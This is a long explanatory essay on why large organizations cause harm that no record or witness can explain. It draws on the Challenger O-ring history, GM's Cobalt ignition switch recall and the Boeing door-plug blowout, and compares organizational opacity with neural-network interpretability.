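# Organizational decisions that no document or individual can explain

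## What does it mean that no document and no person can explain a decision?

Large organizations sometimes cause serious harm that no one ordered in a memo and that nobody inside them says they intended. On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. NASA had kept flying shuttles with booster-rocket seals it knew were flawed. General Motors took a decade to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt, whose ignition switch could slip to "Accessory" while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certified the model as safe in 2017.

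Investigators had plenty of material. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to find out why the recall took so long, told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that his firm had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. The sociologist Diane Vaughan read the Challenger papers at the National Archives expecting to find that managers had broken the rules, but she says in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she found NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure.

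It is puzzling that people can know so much about a decision and still find no document or person that can explain it. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that, for the Cobalt switch, "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker" was impenetrable. Such a statement can be true, but it is also convenient for anyone who did make a decision, and the same inquiry traced the approval of the faulty switch to a single engineer.

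### Five situations that look alike from outside

An investigator who finds no explanation in the files or interviews may be facing any of five situations. Somebody may have written the explanation down, and the organization later lost or withheld it. One person may know it and refuse to say. Somebody may have done something that nobody recorded. The pieces may all be on record, but nobody has put them together. Or there may have been no single moment of decision to record.

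A puzzle in cryptography shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects on which much digital security depends. Each came with a "seed", a long number that fixes some of the curve's parameters. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency had supplied the seeds without explanation. Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee at the centre of the story, recalled that they came from a joking sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". The colleague who wrote the code did not remember the details, and they could find no archives. For a quarter of a century, outsiders could not tell whether the agency had lost the explanation, was hiding it or had never written it down, and some suspected a deliberate weakness. Solinas had misremembered. In October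 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic found that the seeds were the output of an ordinary random-number generator started from the clock, and Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with his own code.

It is just as hard to tell whether someone has forgotten a decision or is choosing not to talk about it, because the transcript can be identical in either case. A GM engineer approved a change to the ignition switch in 2006 and kept the old part number, which misled the company's own investigators for years. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that he denied the change when colleagues asked in 2009 and again later under oath, and that he claimed not to remember authorizing it.

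The clearest recent case of an act that nobody recorded is the opening of a panel that later blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 over Oregon in January 2024. The panel, called a door plug, fills an unused exit, and the four bolts that should have held it were missing. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the accident report of the US transport safety board, establishes that Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could replace some rivets. Boeing's rules required a "removal record", a form listing each step needed to put the part back and who must sign for it, but nobody made one. A log entry from 7 a.m. on September 18, 2023 records the door manager's statement that a mechanic was opening the door. Badge data place the manager and four of his team at the fuselage that morning. None of those who gave interviews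 or statements said they knew who had opened it.

Somebody once knew the explanation in these three situations, but nobody did in the other two, which are the ones that make organizations philosophically interesting. At GM, engineers knew from the start of production that the switch turned too easily, but they considered the resulting stalls a nuisance. From 2007, other employees knew that airbags in Cobalts were failing to deploy. Valukas testified that GM's own databases contained the information linking the two problems, and people outside the company made the connection that same year. Challenger comes closer to having no moment of decision. Managers overruled engineers to launch, but that argument would have gone differently if damaged seals had not already become acceptable. This acceptance has no specific date because it grew flight by flight as the shuttle kept coming back.

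The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a system as opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, infers that opacity is always relative to someone. A company that hides a memo is opaque to the inquiry but transparent to whoever holds the memo. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) uses the term "shallow opacity" for the corresponding case in computing, where a system is opaque only to its users. When the pieces of an explanation are scattered, or no moment of decision ever occurred, insiders cannot explain the conduct either. *Distributed opacity* is a name for that condition, in which the conduct has causes spread over many parts, none of which contains or can state the explanation.

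Humphreys' definition also specifies a time, which matters because people can later put scattered pieces of knowledge together. GM's staff understood in 2013 that the switch had changed, after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and compared them. When nobody can explain a decision, it is often because nobody has yet had the time, money or motive to investigate it.

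Real cases also mix the five. At GM, a witness said he could not remember and the facts had not been put together, and each problem made the other worse. The volume of information can also help hide an explanation. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), a framework for holding automated systems to account, lists among its types of opacity cases where people deliberately or accidentally present information in an inaccessible way.

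### What records and witnesses can establish

The *paper trail* is everything an organization leaves behind in writing, such as memos, minutes, emails, forms and test reports. It is especially useful because it preserves what people wrote before they knew how things would turn out. It can establish dates, exact wording, who received a warning and who signed. It also contains the *official rationale*, the reason the organization put on record for what it did.

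A written record leaves out whatever people chose not to write. Some GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes this detail in connection with the company's legal worries. The unchanged part number is a worse problem, because that record existed and was misleading. Even a complete, honest record can be misunderstood by a reader who does not know the trade. Vaughan concluded from the transcript of a NASA manager's questioning that the commission investigating Challenger did not understand the language NASA people used, and so misread how they had decided.

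*Testimony*, meaning what participants later say they knew, did and intended, can fill some of these gaps. Only a participant can say what a phrase in the minutes meant to the people in the room, or that everyone nodded and nobody planned to act. But memory fails even without an obvious motive to mislead, as Solinas's did, and witnesses in an inquiry usually have jobs or reputations at stake. Valukas therefore checked what employees told him against the documents and other witnesses. That is about the best anyone can do, but while cross-checking catches false statements, it cannot produce a fact that no witness knew and no document contains.

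Physical evidence can sometimes explain a decision when no document or person can. In the door-plug case, no form recorded that the bolts were missing and no worker reported it. The NTSB could still conclude that they were gone before the panel tore loose, because the bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have left.

### Three standards of explanation

Whether anyone can explain a decision depends on what counts as explaining it. At least three standards are in common use, and people often switch between them without noticing.

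One is *prediction*. In this sense, a person understands a system if they can say what it will do in conditions they have not yet seen. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, the philosopher Carl Hempel counted the practical wish to foresee changes, and if possible control them, among the chief motives for doing science. Many philosophers would say that prediction is related to explanation but is not a form of it. Still, it has the advantage that it can be checked. The conditions need to be new because a forecaster who only repeats last year's pattern may fail as soon as something changes.

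A more demanding standard requires an explanation to identify *which change would have altered the outcome*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes one version, due to Michael Strevens, in which an explanation includes all and only the causal influences that made a difference. An explanation of why a window broke would include the rock but not the exact pattern of the cracks. The door plug case meets this standard, because Boeing's engineers worked out that one of the two lower bolts would have been enough to keep the panel from moving upward. Still, it is possible to know what makes a difference without knowing how. A drug trial, for example, can establish that a medicine causes recovery without showing how it works in the body.

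There are also *reasons*, the considerations on which someone acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes reasons that justify an act from reasons that motivate it, using the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity would justify the tax. But if ministers passed it because some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, the official rationale, however sound, is not why they acted. The entry also discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, though nothing justifies it. False beliefs explain much organizational harm in the same way. GM's engineers debated whether fixing the switch was worth the cost because they wrongly believed it was not a safety matter.

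A person can predict an office's decisions without knowing how to change them. Suppose a town's housing office handles most applications in three weeks and some in five months. A volunteer who helps applicants notices that the slow ones come from people with two surnames. Her forecasts stay accurate even after the office introduces a new form, but she doesn't know how to speed up a file. Then one applicant sends in the same papers with a hyphen between the surnames, and the office clears them in three weeks. After a few more trials, the volunteer knows that adding the hyphen shortens the wait.

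These people waited because the office's software reads only the first surname and moves mismatches to a separate queue, which nobody was emptying. The clerk who used to empty it had retired, and the manager who saved money by not replacing him had never heard of the queue. The programmer, the clerk and the manager each had a sensible reason for what they did, but nobody had a reason for the delay. An inquiry that looked for one would find only the manual's explanation that long delays are due to fraud checks, which is true of other files but not of these.

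A director may also explain honestly why she refused one application, yet nobody, including her, could use that explanation to predict how she will decide the next.

### Explaining conduct and assigning blame

Explaining why something happened is a separate task from deciding who deserves blame for it. Valukas kept the two apart in his testimony. His job, he told the senators, was to find out why the recall took so long, and he left the credibility of witnesses and any civil or criminal guilt to government officials, judges and juries. (GM did not wait for them: it dismissed 15 employees after his report.)

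Explaining a decision and assigning blame for it need different evidence. Blame depends on what a particular person knew and could have done. The NTSB could not say who opened the door plug, or whether that person had enough training to understand why the missing form mattered. It still identified Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight as a probable cause. The instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than directions, and workers had been failing to comply with it for at least ten years. These findings explain the lapse without settling how much blame anyone deserves. Similarly, Vaughan's view that mistakes in organizations are "socially organized and systematically produced" can guide a search for causes, but someone who accepts it may still think that a given manager should have listened.

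### Why neural networks invite the comparison

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a lending system, for instance, it takes an applicant's income, age and address and produces an estimate of risk. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own *weights*, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are among the network's *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it processes an input, and they stay fixed while the network is in use. The intermediate results are its *activations*, which differ for every input. The language models behind today's chatbots have billions of parameters.

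Developers choose the general design, the learning procedure and the data, as Zednik points out, and the procedure finds the parameter values in a process called *training*. Training typically starts from random numbers, compares the network's output on an example with the output the developers want, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with further examples an enormous number of times. The resulting network can work very well even though no person decided how it should work.

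Anyone with access to the network can therefore read every number in it and record every activation as it runs. Nothing is missing or withheld. Yet no single number explains why the network acts as it does, because the parameters have their effects jointly, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that the individual parts often fail to match any role a person could name. This is much more like the scattered pieces at GM than like a lost memo. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a network can contain information without using it, and that a part can matter to the result while its role remains unknown. Similarly, the presence of a warning in a company's files does not prove that it played any part in the decision.

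Decision-makers can use opacity as an excuse whether a decision came from an organization or an algorithm. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) accepts that training often produces complicated and unintuitive relations between input and output, but argues that the obstacle to useful disclosure is exaggerated, because a company can still reveal what it trained a system to achieve and on which data. It warns that decision-makers may use technical opacity to avoid accountability, so outsiders should not take claims of opacity at face value.

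## How did NASA come to accept O-ring damage before Challenger?

Engineers identified the flaw that destroyed Challenger more than eight years before the accident and wrote about it many times. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, traces the problem from the booster's design to the last reviews before launch. President Reagan appointed the Commission within a week of the accident, and it is usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, former secretary of state William Rogers. Few organizational failures are as well documented, so Challenger is a good case for examining what is missing when nobody seems to have made a decision.

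### How the joint was meant to work

A shuttle took off with a solid-fuel booster on either side. Morton Thiokol built the boosters' motors in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each motor had four steel cases stacked end to end. Crews assembled the "field joints" between cases at the launch site, slotting the rim of one case into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter inch thick, closed the gap between the metal surfaces, and putty on the inner side kept burning gas away from the rubber.

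At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the first, or primary, ring into the gap. If the primary leaked, the secondary ring was meant to seal in the same way. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch any of these rings.

### What NASA accepted, and on what grounds

In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The metal parts of the joint bent away from each other by as much as 0.052 inches and squeezed the rings less, although Thiokol had calculated that pressure would close the joint more tightly. Thiokol's engineers reported this "joint rotation" but doubted that it would cause much trouble and scheduled no further tests of it.

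Engineers at Marshall disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and he recommended reshaping the metal. He also drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. In the first, they warned of gas leaks and catastrophic failure, and in the second, they flatly rejected Thiokol's defence of the joint. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies. In 1980, a certification committee asked for more full-scale tests. NASA's booster staff answered that existing and planned tests were enough and that larger rings and a tighter fit gave an adequate margin, and the shuttle began flying on those grounds.

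On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Inspectors never found deeper damage in a field joint on any booster they recovered. Nobody seems to have given a reason for accepting the damage, because nobody treated accepting it as a decision. Managers did not raise it at the top-level review before the next launch, and Marshall's staff did not enter it in their problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected that small holes in the putty had let gas strike the ring in a narrow jet, and began testing how crews applied the putty.

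The next step is documented. On December 17, 1982, Marshall's managers moved the joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. In NASA's system, a 1R part could destroy the shuttle only if its backup failed too, while a Criticality 1 part could do so alone. The joint had been rated 1R since 1980, although the entry giving it that rating noted that the secondary O-ring might not seal once pressure passed 40 percent of the expected maximum. Further tests convinced the managers that they could not count on the secondary O-ring.

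Program rules required most systems to survive a single failure, so the joint now needed a waiver, a signed exception to the rules. Michael Weeks, a senior official at NASA headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other managers told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. The written justification was that tests had gone well and that the Air Force's Titan rocket flew safely with one ring in a similar joint. But Titan's tightly fitted insulation took most of the pressure, while in Thiokol's joint the rings had to take most of it.

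Many managers also still believed they nearly always had a working backup, even though the official rationale they relied on was that one ring was enough. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, and two of his colleagues thought the secondary ring would fail only if the parts happened to fit together badly. Neither the new entry nor the waiver includes that qualification.

After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more primary O-rings, Thiokol calculated that a gas jet could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. With that margin of about five percent, the top-level review agreed to fly the next mission "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

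A safety check was causing some of the damage. Before each flight, crews pumped air between the two rings to look for leaks. Putty could hide a leak, so Thiokol and NASA raised the pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi), which blew holes in the putty. Mulloy and a Thiokol manager both testified that they had known this. They accepted it because they wanted proof that each ring could seal at all. Inspectors found field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen, which all had the 200 psi check. (Those are the counts in the Commission's table. Its text puts the later figure at over half.)

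In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its joints at 53°F, the coldest of any launch so far. Hot gas got past the primary O-ring in a field joint for the first time, and a secondary ring showed heat damage. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". By the time of the top-level review, Thiokol's 18-page analysis had been reduced to one chart. The chart left out temperature, and its rationale for flying rested partly on the secondary ring as a backup, although NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup two years earlier.

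Thiokol found worse damage when it took apart a nozzle joint that had flown in April 1985. The primary O-ring had never sealed. Gas had burned away 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary O-ring. In July Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems serious enough to hold up a flight, and then waived it for six launches in a row. He reasoned that the primary must have been unable to seal from the start and that the weaker leak check then used on nozzles had missed the defect. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle, it was suspect for the field joints too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the stronger leak check.

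Thiokol set up a task force to redesign the seals, but in December it asked Marshall to close the problem in the tracking system before the work was finished. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who proposed the closure, said he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the item closed on January 23, 1986. Because of that entry, which Mulloy called an error, Challenger's readiness review showed no open constraint.

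### The teleconference of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. Much of *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, consists of participants' accounts of what followed.

The engineers worried about how quickly the O-rings would seal. Thiokol had squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then drawn the plates apart about as fast as the joint opens. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes. In a real motor, engineers could rely on the secondary O-ring for only about the first 170 milliseconds. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, feared that a cold primary O-ring would seal so slowly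 that the secondary would be out of position by the time it was needed.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. He objected to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch because it might delay the launch until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty.

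Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson tried again to persuade the managers, using photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they were not succeeding. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager present, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, on the grounds that the primary O-ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst case so far and still seal, and that the secondary would be in position if the primary failed.

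In Florida, Thiokol's Allan McDonald kept arguing for a delay. He told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested range. Around 11:30 that night, Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, called Arnold Aldrich, the manager at the next level up. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters but did not mention the argument about the seals. Challenger lifted off the next morning with its joints at an estimated 31°F.

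### What the temperature data showed

During the teleconference someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also had soot behind a primary ring, which seemed to undermine the argument that cold caused the damage. The Presidential Commission printed two plots to show the flaw in this reasoning. The first includes only the seven flights with field-joint damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and shows no clear pattern.

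The second plot adds the sixteen flights without damage, all at 66 degrees or above. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer flights whose boosters were inspected. (The Commission counts twenty warmer flights, including one whose boosters sank.) If the seven cases of damage had fallen at random among the 23 flights, regardless of temperature, the chance that they would include all four cold flights would be about 1 in 250.

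The pattern is less overwhelming than that figure makes it sound, because the dividing line came after the data and because all four cold flights also had the 200 psi leak check. The Commission's table allows a rough test of how much these choices matter:

| Flights with damage or heating | 63°F or colder | 66°F or warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 |
| Field joints, flights with the 200 psi check | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |
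| Field or nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 |

Among flights with the same leak check, O-ring damage is still linked to cold, but the link is much weaker when nozzle joints are included. Ground firings also seemed reassuring, because three motors had fired at between 40 and 49 degrees without damage. However, technicians had smoothed the putty in the test motors beforehand, which they did not do for flight.

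People disagree about whether anyone could have drawn the second plot that night. Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had the evidence but failed to arrange it by temperature. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied in 2002 that the engineers did not have the ring temperatures for all the earlier flights. The testimony gives this reply some support. Mulloy said that the 53-degree figure came from a specific calculation for that launch, and Boisjoly recalled telling the meeting that he could not quantify his concern. The Commission found that neither organization had ever made the full comparison. The damage reports were on file, so the evidence seems to have existed in pieces that nobody had combined.

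### Vaughan's explanation

In the thirteenth month of her project, Vaughan discovered that NASA had followed its own rules. She recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) that she had picked the three most controversial alleged violations for close study and found that none was a violation. She threw out her hypothesis of misconduct and started again.

Her new method, which she calls historical ethnography, uses documents from the time to recover how people then understood what they were doing. She had transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators and more than 122,000 pages of NASA papers. She rebuilt the booster decisions in chronological order and compared what each participant later said with what the papers showed them doing. She didn't interview the five main NASA managers herself until 1992. She explains in *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) that she expected hindsight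 to distort what people told her.

The phrase "acceptable risk" was routine on shuttle charts because a procedure written before the first flight required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks were acceptable. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, was astonished to find the phrase on charts for the boosters, but Vaughan found it on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. She also found that, launch after launch, engineers noticed damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and reclassified it as acceptable. A safe landing then made that judgement a precedent. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had prepared many of those analyses.

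Vaughan's *System Effects* gives a three-part explanation. The first part is the *normalization of deviance*, in which insiders accept a departure from the expected standard step by step until it seems normal to them. The warnings were hard to interpret as they arrived because a flight with O-ring damage would be followed by one without, or the damage had an unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur, or damage became so common that it looked like part of how the machine worked.

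The second part is the *culture of production*, in which tight budgets and a crowded schedule made flying the normal choice unless someone could show a clear threat. NASA stopped flights for a cracked fuel duct, but it put off ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. One booster manager told Vaughan he had spent far more time on the parachutes, because when they failed NASA lost expensive boosters, whereas "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings".

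The third is *structural secrecy*, her term for how division of labour and hierarchy hide the seriousness of a problem without anyone concealing it. Everyone involved knew about the damage, but top officials relied on the booster project to interpret it. Arguments that lasted all day at the lowest level of review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the highest.

The idea gained official standing after a second accident. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the shuttle's wing. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) blames NASA's culture as much as the foam. The board's *History As Cause* (2003) uses "normalization of deviance" in a section heading and notes that foam may have come off on every mission.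 The board concluded that NASA had tolerated the foam loss without sufficient engineering justification.

The foam case fits the pattern well, but the board's verdict is not independent support for Vaughan's theory. She reports in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter. The board also found that some decisions in 2003 went through an informal chain of command outside NASA's rules, which does not fit well with the conformity to rules she had found in 1986.

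### Does her account hold up?

Vaughan's claim about rules holds for the phrase "acceptable risk" but looks weaker for the launch constraint. She says that a constraint only required an extra review, and that the signed, recorded waivers proved people had followed the rules. But under a 1980 Marshall letter that the Presidential Commission quotes, a constraint stayed in force until engineers had resolved the problem or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Nozzle O-rings showed damage or heating on five of the six flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint.

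NASA also required managers to report constraints to Aldrich's level. Nobody did, although Mulloy may well have thought he was following procedure. The Commission found neither the constraint nor any of the waivers in the briefing papers for the flight reviews.

Vaughan also plays down some of the warnings. She accuses the Commission of misrepresenting Ray's 1977 memo by reporting that he had called the design unacceptable, when he had called "no change" unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the joint's history quotes "no change" correctly, and the 1979 memo that Ray drafted is harsher. She is right that "catastrophe" was a standard category at NASA, covering more than 700 parts. However, Boisjoly's use of the word in July 1985 went beyond bureaucratic routine, since he also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

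The sociologist Charles Perrow objected, in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation. On this view, the managers who wanted to launch prevailed because they had the power to overrule the engineers who did not. The Presidential Commission reached a similar conclusion about the night before the launch, finding that Thiokol's management had reversed its recommendation against launching, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

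The participants disagree about how much pressure there was. Boisjoly felt that NASA was asking him to prove the launch unsafe, when reviews normally required proof that it was safe. Lund said the same, but that he had noticed the reversal only days later. Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him. Vaughan points out that the same engineers had earlier secured a two-month delay, and that of the fifteen working engineers on the call, the Commission heard only from the seven who opposed the launch. Boisjoly testified that he never heard an engineer at Thiokol speak in favour of it.

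Power seems to better explain the last half hour, when four managers took the decision away from the people who had argued for delay. Vaughan's account better explains why those people needed so much proof. Shuttles had been coming back with damaged seals for years, so more damage no longer counted as a reason to stop. Boisjoly still disliked her version and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

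At least one decision that night can certainly be traced to one person. When a commissioner asked Reinartz whether he was the one who decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level, he answered, "That is correct, sir." He thought the issue had been settled at his own level. Structural secrecy may explain why that seemed reasonable to him, but he had the information and did not pass it higher.

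### The decision that no document contains

Written warnings about the joint span 1977 to 1985. In October 1985, Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling opened a report on the struggling seal task force with the word "HELP!" Approvals are also on file, with names and reasons. But no document records a decision to accept the accumulated risk of an unreliable backup seal, deeper erosion, cold, and a calculation that had already failed once.

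Three documents come close to explaining why NASA accepted O-ring damage. In the 1983 waiver, NASA accepted that a single leak could destroy the shuttle, but Weeks signed it when erosion was still rare. In August 1985, Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on every case of erosion, and the Presidential Commission thought this history detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The briefers called the lack of a good secondary seal "most critical" but still recommended flying, provided that the joints were clean, properly squeezed and leak-checked at 200 psi. They set no condition on temperature. Thiokol did address temperature in the fax it sent on the night of January 27, but treated the cold as one more departure from a record it already considered safe.

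Each time O-rings were damaged, people judged how far the damage went beyond what they had already accepted. Each of those judgements has an author, but nobody had to sign off on the total increase in accepted damage. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in Challenger's formal readiness papers, a stack several inches thick.

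## Why could an inquiry with 41 million documents not name a decision-maker at General Motors?

The small spring-loaded plunger that held the Chevrolet Cobalt's ignition switch in position was too short, so a driver's knee or a bump in the road could be enough to turn the key. GM required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key from Run to Accessory. Delphi, the supplier, measured most of the original switches it tested at below 10, according to Gardner Web's *Redesigned GM Ignition Switch Didn't Meet Specs*.

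When that happened, the engine cut out and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the frontal airbags could fail to open in a crash. By 2015 GM had acknowledged 15 deaths in such crashes. Jennings and Trautman, in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, put the deaths attributed to the switch at more than 100.

GM admitted the main events in a statement of facts attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. In 2001 and early 2002, early versions of the switch repeatedly failed Delphi's torque tests. Delphi warned that correcting the torque could strain other parts of the switch, add cost and cause delay. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told Delphi to "maintain present course".

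DeGiorgio later testified that he had been preoccupied with the switch's electrical faults and feared that a mechanical change would make them worse, according to the Toledo Blade's *GM redesigned ignition switch to give small cars European feel* (2014). The engineering society ASCE (2014) reports that GM's procedures let him approve a part that missed its specification without review by anyone else. The switch went on sale in the Saturn Ion in 2002 and in the Cobalt in 2004.

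### How a stall became a question of cost

GM test drivers reported stalls in early Ions and Cobalts, and some worked out that the key turned too easily. In November 2004, engineers opened the first of six inquiries over five years into changing the cars still in production. According to MPR News, they reasoned that a driver could still steer to the side of the road after the engine died. Committees therefore weighed each fix against its price.

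One of these committees, VAPIR, brought together engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle so that someone would notice if a fault in one system affected another. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a presentation to the committee on March 1, 2005, which listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which involved improving the switch. Engineers closed the inquiry that month on the grounds that no solution was "an acceptable business case".

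A quality manager opened a second inquiry in May, noting that GM was having to buy Cobalts back from customers. This time the engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key's head with a small hole, which would give a dangling key ring less leverage and cost less than a dollar a car, but they then changed their minds. GM finally adopted the new key in 2009, when one engineer wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea".

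Some employees did see a danger. The Cobalt's vehicle performance manager argued that a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be unsafe and that GM should fix the switch whatever it cost. In *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016), a published House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing, members of Congress read out another warning. An employee whose Chevrolet Impala stalled at 45 miles per hour when she hit a pothole in October 2005 wrote to colleagues, "I am thinking big recall." GM recalled that model in June 2014.

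A separate group at GM, Product Investigations, handled cars already on the road. In June 2005 its senior manager and another safety executive drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could easily switch the car off. That summer the group took the problem to the first meeting in the recall process, where those present decided it was not a safety matter. GM instead sent dealers a bulletin offering a key insert to any customer who complained, and about 430 customers in total received one.

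The senior manager kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin, although he knew customers would use it, to avoid attracting the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. GM staff had recently argued to NHTSA that stalls were not necessarily safety defects, and the agency had agreed. He could therefore have left the word out without thinking the Cobalt was dangerous, but he must have expected the regulator to care. Because of the omission, a dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" would not find the right one.

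### The airbag investigators

The people dealing with the stalls do not seem to have thought about airbags, although some GM employees had understood by 2001 that turning off the ignition would disable the airbags. In July 2004 a woman died in an Ion whose airbags had failed to open. The Ion's airbag module could not record anything after it lost power, so its data did not help explain the failure. After several fatal crashes in Cobalts, whose modules could still record after losing power, the data showed that the key had been at Accessory or Off.

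Keith Young, a Wisconsin state trooper, examined a Cobalt in which two teenagers had died in October 2006. He found the ignition switch in the Accessory position and looked up similar complaints and GM's own bulletin. In February 2007 he correctly reported that the switch position had kept the airbags from opening. GM had an electronic copy of his report that year, but according to MPR News, no engineer investigating the switches reported seeing it until 2014.

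Also in 2007 John Sprague, an engineer who worked with GM's lawyers, began tracking Cobalt crashes in which airbags had failed. He suspected the ignition, noticed that the failures stopped after the 2007 model year, and wondered whether somebody had changed the switch. DeGiorgio had authorized such a change in April 2006, though he later denied it. New cars got a switch with a longer plunger under the old part number.

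GM's lawyers, meanwhile, handled the crashes one lawsuit at a time, an approach Senator Claire McCaskill called "whack-a-mole" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015). In July 2011 the lawyers took the unusual step of calling a meeting with Product Investigations, where Sprague's photographs and data came up. The investigator who took on the case had made little progress by March 2012.

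In spring 2012 engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, and one of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt. They sent a colleague to a bait shop for scales made to weigh fish, and used them to measure the force needed to turn the key. One of the group then found the old customer complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and the next day he told his boss that the ignition switch was probably disabling the airbags. The group had combined in about a day facts that people at GM had held separately for years. Groups in psychology experiments similarly overlook information that only some of their members know. In May the engineers returned with better instruments and confirmed that most cars from model years 2003 to 2007 fell below the specification for turning force, while later ones did not.

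### What the inquiry found in the committee papers

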